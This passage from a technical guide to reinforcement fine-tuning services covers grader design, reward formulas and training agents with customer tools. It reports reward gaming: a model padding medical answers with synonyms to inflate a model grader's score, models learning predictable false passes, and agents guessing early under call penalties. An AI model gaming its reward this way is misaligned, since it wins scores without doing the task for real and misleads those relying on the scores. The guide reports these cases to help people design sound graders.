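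The trained and untrained models also differ in only a few places. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an untrained model write answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens, yet recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on difficult competition problems. Just making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. If a large improvement depends on so few decisions, a small dataset may be enough to teach them.

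Longer training may also improve a model's reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued another run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they interpret as a modest gain in reasoning.

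Reinforcement training may be more able to add new abilities when tasks involve tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 200 problems. It went through the set ten times and answered each problem eight times per pass, for a total of 16,000 attempts. They then tested it on 100 questions where the agent had to use the result of one search to choose the next. With up to 64 attempts per question, the untrained agent solved 77, the reinforcement-trained agent solved 81, and an agent trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved 73.

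The evidence that reinforcement training improved the agent is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent missed, and the reverse happened once. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The advantage over imitation training is more convincing. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

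Customers can start collecting data before the debate is settled. If the model sometimes gets a case right within 64 attempts, a few dozen similar cases may make it more reliable. If it never does, training has no successful attempt to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, so a thousand more equally hard cases won't help.

### Building the dataset in stages

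Customers should first set aside cases for testing. An insurer with 400 past claims could keep 200 for testing and use the rest for training. A five-point gain is ten claims in a test of 200 but only two or three in a test of 50. The test claims should have the same mix of damage, policies and outcomes as the claims the model will handle.

The insurer can then train on sets of different sizes while keeping the number of attempts the same:

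| Training claims | Answers per claim | Passes | Scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 8 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 8 | 5 | 8,000 |

With the same batch size, each run also makes the same number of updates, so a better result with 200 claims would suggest that variety helps. Cognition's published figures can't separate the effects of variety and longer training. At 3.5 cents per rollout, each run would cost about $280, plus any charges for a model grader.

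If the three results are similar, collecting thousands more claims of the same kind is unlikely to help much, and the insurer should look at the grader or train for longer. If the score rises with each larger set, more data is probably worth paying for. The insurer can sort the model's remaining mistakes by type and collect new training claims of those types, keeping the test claims out of training. For example, if the model still makes mistakes on theft claims, adding 20 of those claims could help more than adding another 200 burst pipe claims.

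## Writing the grader

A good grader ranks answers to a prompt the way an expert would, and the simplest grader that does this is usually the best choice. Microsoft advises customers to put disproportionate effort into the grader, and prefers text checks and code to a second language model because they are faster, cheaper and more consistent.

### Comparing text

OpenAI's *Graders* describes the grader types available for its service, and Microsoft Foundry uses nearly the same ones. An exact string check returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. It suits a label, a clause number or a multiple-choice letter, but it also fails answers over details that may not matter, such as "Yes" when the reference is "yes" or "1" when the reference is "1.0".

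A looser version passes any answer that contains the reference. That would be a bad choice for an insurer whose reference answer is "covered", because "not covered" would also pass. The insurer can instead have the model return its decision in a separate field and check that field for an exact match.

Text similarity graders score, from 0 to 1, how closely the answer resembles the reference. They suit tasks where the wording should match, such as copying a clause from a contract, but they are poor at judging meaning. ROUGE-1, one of the available measures, counts shared words. If the reference is "The policy covers the burst pipe", the wrong answer "The policy excludes the burst pipe" scores 0.83 because it shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "Yes, the insurer must pay for the leak" scores only 0.29.

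### Python graders

A Python grader can check anything that a short program can calculate. The customer writes a function called `grade`, which receives the model's output and the dataset row for that prompt. The insurer could use this one to score a payout:

```python
import re

def grade(sample, item) -> float:
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d[\d,]*\.?\d*", sample["output_text"])
    if len(numbers) != 1:
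        return 0.0
    payout = float(numbers[0].replace(",", ""))
    if item["payout"] == 0:
        return 1.0 if payout == 0 else 0.0
    error = abs(payout - item["payout"]) / item["payout"]
    return max(0.0, 1.0 - 10 * error)
```

If the correct payout is $1,200, an answer of $1,140 is 5% too low and scores 0.5. An answer that is off by 10% or more, or that gives more than one amount, scores 0.

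Two lines keep the function from crashing. One removes commas, because Python can't convert "1,200" to a number. The other avoids dividing by the correct payout when it is zero, as it is for every rejected claim. OpenAI scores a crash as 0, so without these lines training would discourage some correct answers. On Microsoft's service, too many crashes make the whole job fail.

OpenAI limits a Python grader to 2 minutes of run time, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space and 256 kB of code. OpenAI supplies libraries for mathematics, chemistry, biology and database queries. The grader has no network access, so it can't look up a live price or call the insurer's own software, but the customer can put any facts the grader needs in the dataset row.

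### Model graders

A model grader sends the answer to a second language model with instructions for scoring it. This is useful when correct answers can differ a lot in wording, as in explanations or summaries. OpenAI asks the grader model for its reasoning steps as well as a number, and scores the answer 0 if the reply contains no number. OpenAI recommends very detailed instructions, with examples of great, fair and poor answers.

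Microsoft suggests starting with a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, and moving to a larger one once the instructions are stable. The customer should compare the two models' scores before switching, as they should when a grader model is retired and has to be replaced.

### Amazon's versions and graders the customer hosts

On Amazon Bedrock, a code grader is a Lambda function. It receives the conversation, the reference answer and any extra fields, and returns an overall score. It can also return separate measures, such as accuracy and policy compliance.

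AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists seven ready-made templates. Three are for code graders: one checks mathematical answers, one checks format, and one is a general skeleton. The other four are instructions for a model grader, covering instruction following, summaries, reasoning, and whether an answer is faithful to the supplied documents. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes only Lambda functions, so a customer who wants a model grader has to call it from inside the function.

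Lambda stops a function after 3 seconds by default, which is too short for most model graders. The customer can raise the limit to 15 minutes, but slow graders hold up training. A sample configuration in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* allows 12 grader calls at once. If each call scored one answer, 500 answers would take about 7 minutes at 10 seconds per call, or 42 seconds at one second per call.

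Some graders have to run on the customer's own machines because they need a simulator, a private database or more time. After each rollout, OpenAI's Agent RFT beta calls a web address chosen by the customer. Amazon offers something similar through Nova Forge, a paid subscription that AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* recommends for graders that need more than 15 minutes.

| Service | Code grader | Time limit | Outside calls | Model grader |
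|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Python | 2 minutes | Agent RFT beta only | Built in |
| Microsoft Foundry | Python | 2 minutes | Private preview | Built in |
| Bedrock, Nova 2 Lite | Lambda | 15 minutes | Yes | Built in |
| Bedrock, open-weight models | Lambda | 15 minutes | Yes | Called from Lambda |
| Nova Forge | Customer's own server | More than 15 minutes possible | Yes | Customer's choice |
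| Tinker, Together | Customer's own program | Customer's choice | Yes | Customer's choice |

A customer who hosts the grader also has to keep it running. If the grader returns 0 whenever its database is unavailable, training treats good answers from that period as bad ones. Retrying the call or pausing the job is safer than returning a placeholder score.

### Combining scores in a formula

A combined grader applies a formula to the scores from several other graders. OpenAI and Microsoft support arithmetic and functions such as `min`, `max` and `floor`. `min(a, b)` gives a high score only if both scores are high. `floor(a + 0.25)` turns a score between 0 and 1 into a pass or fail, with the pass mark at 0.75.

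The security-policy example in OpenAI's guide shows how much the choice of formula matters. The model answers each question about the fictional company Copernicus with a label and a short explanation.

An exact string check scores the label. A model grader gives the explanation 1 if it is fully correct, 0.75 if it has minor omissions, 0.5 if it lacks key details or speculates, 0.25 if it is significantly inaccurate, and 0 if it is completely wrong or invents parts of the policy. The overall score is:

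$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{label} + 0.5 \times \text{explanation}$$

Suppose the question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the right label is "needs review". The table shows how five possible answers would score with OpenAI's formula and two alternatives.

| Answer | OpenAI's formula | label × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) | label × explanation |
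|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, full explanation (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right label, minor omission (0.75) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Right label, invented explanation (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong label, full explanation (1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, plausible explanation (0.75) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

With OpenAI's formula, a wrong label with a plausible explanation scores 0.375, close to the 0.5 for a right label with an invented explanation. A wrong label with a full explanation also scores 0.5. This odd combination is possible because OpenAI's model grader receives the explanation without the label or the question, so it can't check the explanation against them.

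The second formula gives a score of zero unless the label is right, which breaks the tie between the third and fourth answers. It also changes which answers training reinforces. Suppose a group contains the third answer, the fourth answer and two copies of the fifth. Under OpenAI's formula, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, and the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training would reinforce the wrong label in the fourth answer as strongly as the right one in the third. Under the second formula, the advantages are +1.73 for the right label and −0.58 for each wrong one.

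However, a group with four wrong labels gets four zeros and provides no training signal, whereas OpenAI's formula could still teach the model to write better explanations. The condition also leaves a right label with an invented explanation at 0.5. A company that sends these answers to its own customers may find that too generous, since a false security claim could cause more trouble than a question left for review. Such a company could multiply the two scores instead, as in the last column.

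The instructions to the model grader need the same care. Under OpenAI's instructions, an explanation that invents policy details should score 0. But one of the worked examples in those instructions gives 0.5 to the claim that Copernicus encrypts data in transit, which is not in the policy. If the grader model follows the example, a response with the correct label and that explanation scores 0.75 overall.

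The weights in a formula can also be misleading, because any part of the score that is the same for every answer in a group cancels out. If a format check is worth 0.3 and every answer passes it, the check raises the reported reward by 0.3 but has no effect on training. If all four labels in a group are right, the update depends entirely on the explanation scores, however little weight the customer gave them.

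### Partial credit or pass and fail

OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because they show the model which changes help. Cosine, which builds coding agents for large companies, had trouble with this approach. According to AI Engineer, its first grader gave partial credit for trying things out, and the model began improving its coding style and tone instead of reliably producing code that worked.

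Cosine then changed the grader so that an attempt earned nothing unless the final code passed its tests. A rule this strict can leave very few successes to learn from, so Cosine used larger batches and more compute to get enough of them. GPT-5 could already solve some of the tasks before training, which also helped.

Once code passed the tests, Cosine scored the qualities it had set aside. A model grader penalized wordiness, emojis and an unprofessional tone. The agent also earned more if it checked its own work before reporting success, by running tests, reading the terminal output and using an automatic tool that looks for likely mistakes. OpenAI's presenters didn't give Cosine's weights, but a formula of this kind could be:

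$$\text{score} = \text{tests} \times (0.7 + 0.2 \times \text{style} + 0.1 \times \text{self-testing})$$

Working code earns at least 0.7, and broken code earns 0 however well written it is. If every attempt in a group passes, their scores differ only because of style and self-testing. These two criteria could therefore determine most of the updates late in training, when the model passes most tests. A team using this formula should keep checking that the pass rate hasn't fallen.

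Before training, some of Cosine's runs had more than 100 messages. After training, the agent stopped producing such long runs and became much faster. OpenAI's presenters also said it reached the state of the art on several benchmarks, but didn't name the benchmarks or give scores. They didn't compare the two graders at the same batch size either, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stricter rule and how much from the extra computing.

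Partial credit makes more sense when a partly correct answer is useful. A doctor can use a list that ranks the right gene second, so a score of 0.7 seems reasonable. A program that fails its tests may be useless even if the code is tidy. The insurer could give partial credit for finding the right section of the policy but the wrong clause, since an adjuster would then have less to read.

### Rubrics

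Some tasks have no single reference answer. The customer can instead write a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and ask a model grader which ones an answer meets. With weight wⱼ for requirement j, and cⱼ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a letter rejecting a claim, the insurer might give 5 points for naming the right clause, 2 for stating the relevant facts, 2 for explaining how to appeal and 1 for a courteous tone. A letter that only names the right clause would then score 0.5, the same as one that names the wrong clause but does everything else well. If the wrong clause makes a letter unusable, the insurer should make naming the right one a condition, as Cosine did with its tests.

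In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Giving the grader model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked better than adding up scores for the separate requirements, as in the formula. Models trained with their best method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical question answering, than models trained with a grader that gave a general rating without a rubric.

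HealthBench uses rubrics to score answers, so it may favor a model trained with them. A fine-tuning tutorial from OpenAI (2025) also uses custom graders based on rubrics, with synthetic medical questions inspired by HealthBench. An insurer would need to check that the gain also appears when its own adjusters judge the letters.

### OpenAI's experiment with three graders

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a useful example because it includes the graders as well as the scores. The model, o4-mini, reads a description of a patient and answers a question with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI randomly selected 100 training cases and 100 test cases from a public dataset and trained the model with three graders in turn.

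The first grader gave 85% of the weight to text similarity and 15% to an exact match. The untrained model averaged between 0.57 and 0.59 on the training cases. This figure is an average of partial credit, although OpenAI calls it accuracy. In one run, 84 of the 100 answers scored below 1. One of them, "gallstone ileus", earned 0.82 because the reference spelled it "gall stone ileus". Another, "hypopituitarism" (a hormone deficiency), earned 0.48 when the right answer was "pituitary adenoma" (a tumor). The reward stayed flat during training.

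OpenAI then used GPT-4.1 as a model grader. It could award 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a synonym, 0.35 for a disease in the same family and 0.15 for shared words. A correct synonym that shared no words with the reference could score 0.70, while a related but wrong disease with a shared word could score 0.50. Scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 points, but mainly because the model being trained had learned to pad its one-phrase answers with synonyms and treatment plans.

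The third grader, also GPT-4.1, chose one of six levels of clinical similarity, which made up 90% of the score, and text similarity made up the other 10%. A correct synonym now earned at least 0.90, while "beta-thalassemia minor" earned 0.488 when the right answer was "beta-thalassemia major". The gap between a correct synonym and a closely related wrong answer roughly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.41.

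After training with the third grader, OpenAI used it to score three runs of each model on the test cases.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original o4-mini | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |
| Trained o4-mini | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |

Training raised the average by about 5 points. The trained model beat o3 by 4 points, less than the 6-point difference between o3's best and worst runs. The trained model also used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 424 for the original model, so each answer probably costs several times as much.

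The same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. OpenAI checked the grader with o3 and warned that a real project would need review by medical experts. The tutorial also includes a chart of score distributions, in which the number of answers in the top fifth of the range fell from 46 to 39 after training. OpenAI labels these scores as the third grader's, but they appear to come from the first, because their averages are too low for the third and the individual scores printed alongside fit the first grader's formula. The trained model had probably moved away from the reference wording, and the tutorial doesn't establish whether its medical judgment improved.

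The third grader's instructions also contain a mistake. One worked example gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis". But the instructions deduct 0.05 for omitting "acute", which would reduce the score to 0.793.

The example also gives the text similarity of these two phrases as about 0.78, but it is actually 0.67, because the edit distance (the number of characters that have to change) is 6 out of 18. Language models can easily get such calculations wrong. It would be better for the model grader to choose only the level of clinical similarity, and for a text similarity grader and a formula to do the arithmetic.

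### Testing the grader before training

A customer can find most mistakes like these by scoring saved answers before paying for a training run. OpenAI recommends starting with answers that experts have already ranked and checking that the grader ranks them the same way. The insurer could take 50 claims and collect a good, a fair and a poor answer to each. If the grader often ranks a fair answer above a good one, the insurer should rewrite the instructions or the formula before training.

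The next test compares the grader's scores with people's scores. By AWS's standard, a model grader should agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. If two adjusters agree on 85% of letters, the grader should agree with the adjusters on at least 85%. The saved answers should include real output from the base model, since examples written by staff may not contain the mistakes the model makes.

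Overall agreement can hide a serious problem when correct answers are rare. A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false failure is a right answer that it rejects. If the model is right with probability p, the grader passes a fraction f of wrong answers and it rejects a fraction m of right ones, then:

$$\text{share of passed answers that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-m)p}$$

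The table uses a grader that makes the correct decision 90% of the time, with f and m both at 10%.

| Model's success rate | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 68% |

When the model's success rate is 5%, about two-thirds of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. Right answers still pass nine times as often as wrong ones, so if the false passes are random, training should slowly improve the model. A predictable false pass is much worse because the model can learn to produce it every time, so the insurer should read the false passes as well as count them.

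False failures can also reveal errors in the data. OpenAI noticed that o3 and the trained o4-mini sometimes scored 0 on the same medical cases, which suggested that the reference answers were wrong. Having an expert check those cases first would probably be cheaper than another training run.

A model grader also needs a stability test. The insurer could score 50 answers ten times each and measure how much each answer's score varies. If that variation is about 0.1, the grader can't reliably separate two answers that differ by 0.1 in quality, and training will reinforce the noise. Setting the grader's temperature to 0 can make its scores less random, but OpenAI doesn't allow this setting for reasoning models. Averaging four independent scores would halve the random variation at four times the price.

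Simple faults in the setup can also ruin a run. Microsoft warns that if the grader refers to a field that isn't in the data, the job may fail silently or score answers incorrectly. OpenAI provides one command that checks a grader's definition and another that scores a sample answer. The insurer should try at least these cases:

- a blank answer
- a correct answer in an unusual format
- a very long answer with the correct decision somewhere in it
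- an answer that lists every possible decision
- a claim where the correct payout is zero

A grader that passes every test may still fail on answers that appear only during training, such as the padded medical answers. OpenAI therefore suggests a small training run before a full one. The insurer can have its adjusters score 50 answers from the partly trained model without seeing the grader's scores. Any answers that the grader scored much too high or too low can then go into the saved set, which the insurer uses to test every later version of the grader.

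## Training agents that call the customer's tools

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a company database, and using the results to decide what to do next. In Agent RFT, the model calls the customer's tools during training, so one rollout can contain a dozen decisions. The customer also has to keep the tools running, in addition to supplying the tasks and the grader.

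In OpenAI's ordinary service, the model proposed a tool call, the grader scored it, and the rollout ended before the tool ran. OpenAI suggests giving half the score for the right tool name and half for the right arguments, so an insurer's model that proposed the right tool, `find_policy`, with the wrong policy number would score 0.5. Training this way could teach a model to write better calls, but not what to do when the database returns two policies or none, because the model never saw a result.

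Agent RFT lets the model call tools that the customer hosts at public web addresses. It can also send the finished rollout to a grader that the customer hosts at another address. According to AI Engineer, this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training.

### One rollout from question to score

OpenAI's example uses FinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial reports that take some arithmetic to answer. FinQA gives the model the right report along with each question. Zi and Hang made the task harder by giving the model only the question and making it search about 2,800 documents for the report, with a limit of 10 tool calls.

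The model had three tools. `search` finds passages by keyword or by similarity of meaning, `list` shows the files in a folder, and `cat` returns a whole document. One question asks for Intel's five-year cumulative return in 2013. A successful rollout could go like this:

1. OpenAI gives the rollout a unique identifier and sends the model the question.
2. The model reasons about where to look and calls `search` for Intel's 2013 report. OpenAI sends the call to the customer's server with the identifier attached.
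3. The server runs the search, records the call under that identifier and returns the matching passages. OpenAI adds them to the model's context window.
4. The model reads the passages, calls `cat` to open the report and finds the relevant figures on page 13. This call carries the same identifier.
5. The model does the arithmetic and answers 114%.
6. The grader compares the answer with the reference and returns a score.

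Hundreds of rollouts may call the same server at once, so the customer needs the identifier to tell which search belongs to which rollout. The customer can also use it to record what happens in each rollout, such as the number of calls or the files the model changed, and use that record in the final score.

Microsoft's *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a private preview of the same features on o4-mini and GPT-5, gives the format of these messages. The grader receives the model's output, the full dataset row and the identifier, and returns a single number. An insurer could use the identifier to check whether the model opened the policy before deciding a claim, and give a correct decision a lower score if the model hadn't.

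OpenAI used a model grader for FinQA, even though the answers are numbers, so that a right answer wouldn't be marked wrong for being written as "1.14" instead of "114%".

### How one score shapes many decisions

Credit assignment, the problem of telling useful steps from useless ones, now extends to tool calls. The tokens in these calls get the same advantage as the rest of the model's output. Search results are also in the context window, but training doesn't adjust their probability because the model didn't write them.

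Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Intel question and gets four right. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The model starts with a short search in four of the attempts and pastes the whole question into the search in the other four.

| First call | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum of advantages |
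|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "Intel 2013 return" | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Search for the whole question | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Training makes the short search more likely, even though the grader didn't score the searches. If the model also made a pointless `list` call in two right and two wrong attempts, the advantages for that call would add up to zero, so training on this group wouldn't make the call less likely.

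Longer rollouts make the problem harder because a single score covers more decisions. If a model finds the right report and reads the right page but gets the final subtraction wrong, training on that rollout would discourage all three steps.

Another option is Amazon's SageMaker service, where a command described in AWS's *UpdateReward* accepts one reward for each turn, meaning one action by the agent and the response it receives. The insurer could reward the model for opening the right policy even if it later chose the wrong clause. But the insurer would have to know which intermediate steps are useful. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* warns that a reward for making tool calls teaches an agent to make as many as it can.

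### What FinQA training changed

Validation reward rose from 0.53 to 0.65 in about 50 training steps, closing about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The model also used fewer reasoning tokens and fewer tool calls as training went on. Zi and Hang don't say how many validation questions they used. The same model grader supplied the reward and the reported score, but it had a reference number to check against.

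VideoToBlog's *Build Hour*, a machine-written summary of an OpenAI demonstration from November 2025, gives more detailed figures for a different FinQA run. Within ten steps, the average number of tool calls fell from 6.9 to 4.2 and reasoning tokens from about 2,500 to 1,500, both drops of about 40%, while the validation score rose by 11 points. Average response time fell by only about 10%, or five seconds. If the summary is accurate, large cuts in tool calls and reasoning may save little time, so a customer who wants faster answers should measure response time directly.

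The summary also reports a test in which the original model answered each of 100 validation questions three times. Its scores varied substantially between attempts on only about 15% of the questions. Many of the others were probably too easy or too hard to provide a training signal, though some may have been useful, because three attempts can easily miss a rare success.

### Tool budgets

A customer can also use the reward to limit tool calls. In OpenAI's example, a rollout that makes an eleventh call ends immediately with a score of −1, while one that reaches a final answer gets 0.7. OpenAI's presenters say models learn to stay within the limit and do at least as well on the task as before.

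The size of the penalty matters. Suppose one rollout in a group of four is right, one is wrong, and two go over the limit. The table uses the GRPO formula to compare a penalty of −1 with a reward of 0 for the two that go over.

| Rollout | Score with penalty | Advantage | Score without penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer within the limit | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer within the limit | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
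| Eleventh call | −1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Eleventh call | −1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the penalty, training reinforces the wrong answer because it scored above the group's average. The model may learn to guess early rather than risk another search. AWS similarly warns that penalizing the number of turns can teach an agent to answer before it has enough information. The effect fades once the model stops going over the limit, because wrong answers then score below the average again. By then, though, the model may no longer check.

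The limit therefore needs to allow enough turns to do the task properly. AWS suggests counting the turns a person would need and multiplying by 1.5, rounding up. If an adjuster needs six lookups to decide a claim, the insurer would allow nine. AWS uses eight turns for its own example, a benchmark of company procedures called SOP-Bench.

A model can make several calls in one turn, so limiting turns is different from limiting calls. Cognition's agent learned to run many searches at once, which would fit easily within a limit of eight turns but might exceed a limit of ten calls. Limiting turns makes more sense if the customer mainly cares about waiting time, while limiting calls is better if each call costs money.

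### Qodo's code research agent

Qodo's agent answers developers' questions about large codebases, using tools to search them and retrieve files. Qodo trained GPT-5 using the share of relevant facts it found as the reward. As that share rose from 0.68 to 0.74, the number of tool-call steps fell by 10–15% and the model wrote half as many tokens in its calls.

The original GPT-5 sometimes made more than 15 calls to answer one question. After training, those runs disappeared and most questions took about two to four calls. OpenAI's presenters gave no response times, but eliminating the very long runs may matter more to users than a small change in the average, because a developer who usually waits ten seconds will notice an occasional one-minute wait.

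It isn't obvious why the model learned to make fewer calls. The published reward counts only the facts found, so an extra search can't lower the score. Perhaps the model had got lost in most of the longest runs, and they scored badly for that reason. Qodo may also have used a call limit that OpenAI didn't mention. A customer who copies the reward without a limit may not get the same reduction in calls.

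### Keeping rollouts apart and tools running

Rollouts must not affect each other. If one rollout deletes a file that another needs, the second may fail even if its actions were sound, and training will discourage those actions. Cognition gave each rollout its own virtual machine for this reason. For tools that store information, AWS recommends creating fresh resources for each rollout and removing them when it ends, even if it crashes.

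Tool calls can conflict even when rollouts run on separate machines, because a model can call two tools at once within a single rollout. If it updates a claim and reads it at the same time, the result may depend on which call finishes first. Microsoft tells customers to make sure their tools handle such cases, and lets them control whether the model can make parallel calls.

The tools also have to handle much more traffic than a typical internal system. AWS gives the example of a training step with 128 prompts and eight attempts at each, or 1,024 rollouts. If each rollout makes six calls, the customer's server receives 6,144 calls in one step. Microsoft recommends preparing for 50 requests per second, and at that rate the calls would take about two minutes. If each call takes two seconds, the server has to handle 100 at once to keep up that rate.

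Microsoft waits up to 10 minutes for a tool to respond and limits each result to 1 MB. If a document is larger, the model gets an error instead of the text. The insurer should therefore check whether its longest policies exceed the limit before training, and perhaps have the tool return one section at a time.

When a tool returns an error in the 400 range, which usually means a bad request, Microsoft shows the error to the model. A model that asks for a nonexistent policy number can then correct itself. When the error is in the 500 range, which means the server failed, Microsoft retries up to three times and then discards the rollout. If the insurer's tool returns a 500 error for a misspelled policy number, Microsoft will discard the attempts that could have taught the model to avoid the mistake.

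SageMaker's software, by contrast, marks the rollout as failed and reports a reward of 0 unless the customer supplies another value, according to AWS's *sagemaker.train.rft*. VideoToBlog's summary says that Cognition's rollouts also scored 0 when a virtual machine crashed, so the company monitored its machines closely. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of notes on Microsoft's service, warns that even after training, a weak server can leave a job stuck in its final evaluation.

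### Mock tools and live systems

During training, a model tries different actions to learn which ones score well. AWS warns that an agent learning this way on a live system will issue real refunds and delete real records. Microsoft's sample code includes a tool called `delete_by_id`, which is harmless on a test database but could erase records that a customer needs on a live one.

Live data also makes the scores less reliable. If a claim's status changes between Monday and Tuesday, the same series of calls may earn 1 on one day and 0 on the next. AWS recommends a simulated environment in which the same call always gives the same result. It suggests a different approach for each kind of tool:

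- A tool that only reads can replay recorded responses. One SOP-Bench task uses ten such tools, which look up their answers in a file.
- A tool that changes information can use a private copy of the database, with the same starting data for every rollout.
- A tool that runs code or database queries can really run them, but on an isolated machine.

Hang is more cautious about mock tools, which imitate the real ones. He said they are useful for teaching a model to write better calls, but will never be as good as the live tools. They work poorly when the model has to learn to reason about search results. For example, the customer can record the results of searches its staff have made, but the model will try new searches, and the mock tool has nothing realistic to return for those. If it returns "no results" for these, the model learns to stick to the recorded searches, which may not be the best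 ones.

For searches, a frozen copy of the real documents avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's FinQA setup does this, running a real search tool over a fixed collection. The insurer could copy its policies and closed claims onto a separate server, connect the real search software and leave out the payment system. To train the model to make payments, it could add a mock payment tool that checks and records the amount but sends no money.

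AWS reports that training on an aircraft inspection task from SOP-Bench raised the success rate of gpt-oss-20B by 13% and its accuracy on individual fields by about 16%. It doesn't give the starting scores or say whether these are relative gains. The test also came from SOP-Bench, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model trained on simulated tools would handle the delays, missing records and odd formats of a live system. A customer should test the trained model on live read-only tools before relying on it.

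### Multi-turn training in late 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft run the agent themselves and call the customer's tools. According to AWS's *Preparing your agent*, SageMaker instead sends a prompt to the customer's own agent program, which requests each response from the model, runs the tools and reports the reward at the end. Each request to the model carries an identifier, which SageMaker uses to reassemble the rollout.

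This lets the customer train with much the same program it will later use in production. The tools can also stay on a private network, because the agent can collect its tasks from a queue and needs only an outgoing connection. The tool results still go to AWS, however, because the model has to read them.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) announced the service on June 3 with four models: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen 3.6 27B, and a 31-billion-parameter Google Gemma model. AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* lists separate charges for the text the model reads, the text it generates, and updates to its weights. The text the model reads includes the conversation so far, so tools that return whole documents can make training more expensive.

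| Service | Who runs the agent | How the tools connect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agent RFT (closing) | OpenAI | OpenAI calls the customer's web addresses |
| Microsoft Foundry (private preview) | Microsoft | Microsoft calls the customer's web addresses |
| SageMaker | Customer | The customer's agent calls them |
| Fireworks | Customer | The customer's agent calls them |
| Tinker, Together | Customer | The customer's training program calls them |

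Fireworks AI's arrangement is similar to SageMaker's. It gives the agent a model URL that contains the rollout's details, and it records every request sent to that URL. When the agent's logs show that a rollout has finished, Fireworks uses the rollout's identifier to match the logs to the recorded requests.

Tinker and Together leave the whole training loop to the customer, but customers don't have to build every part of it. Microsoft describes using Tinker with OpenEnv, a standard way of packaging the tools and data for a task. Daytona, which sells isolated computing environments, explains that each OpenEnv environment runs as a separate server with commands to reset the task, take a step and check the current state. The training program connects to that server over a network, so the two can run on different machines and use different programming languages.

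NVIDIA's *ProRL Agent* (2026) runs rollouts, tools and grading as a service separate from the training program, because when they are combined, a change to one often requires changes to the other. An insurer that builds its tools this way could move from SageMaker to Tinker by rewriting the connection between its tools and the training service, without rebuilding its test database or payment simulator.

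## Running the job and reading its measurements

The reward curve from a training run shows only whether answers are scoring higher on the customer's grader. Higher-scoring answers may be no better by any other standard, and with a small validation set even the score is unreliable. The customer therefore also needs to read a sample of answers and keep a separate test that experts score.

### From upload to finished model

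The customer uploads a training file and a validation file, then starts a job with a base model, a grader and any settings. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 validation examples. It screens both files when the job starts, so the customer may learn of a problem with the data only after setting everything up. Once a file has passed, later jobs can reuse it without another wait.

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives an example of a six-hour job with only four hours of training. Checking the data's format takes 10 minutes, and screening the data takes 20. The job then waits 30 minutes for a free machine and spends another 30 on setup, such as loading the model. Safety tests take the last half hour. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* describes a similar process and warns that a job may take up to 24 hours.

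During training, the service stops at regular intervals to run the current model on the validation set. The customer can also pause the job, which saves a checkpoint. Once the checkpoint passes the safety tests, the customer can use it like any other fine-tuned model, test it, and then resume training from the same point. Checkpoints also limit how much training is lost if a job fails. In another of OpenAI's examples, a job fails at step 8, and the customer gets the model from step 5 and isn't charged for the lost hour.

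### Choosing the settings

Microsoft recommends the default settings for a first job. The most important ones to understand are the number of passes over the data and the batch size, which is the number of prompts in each update.

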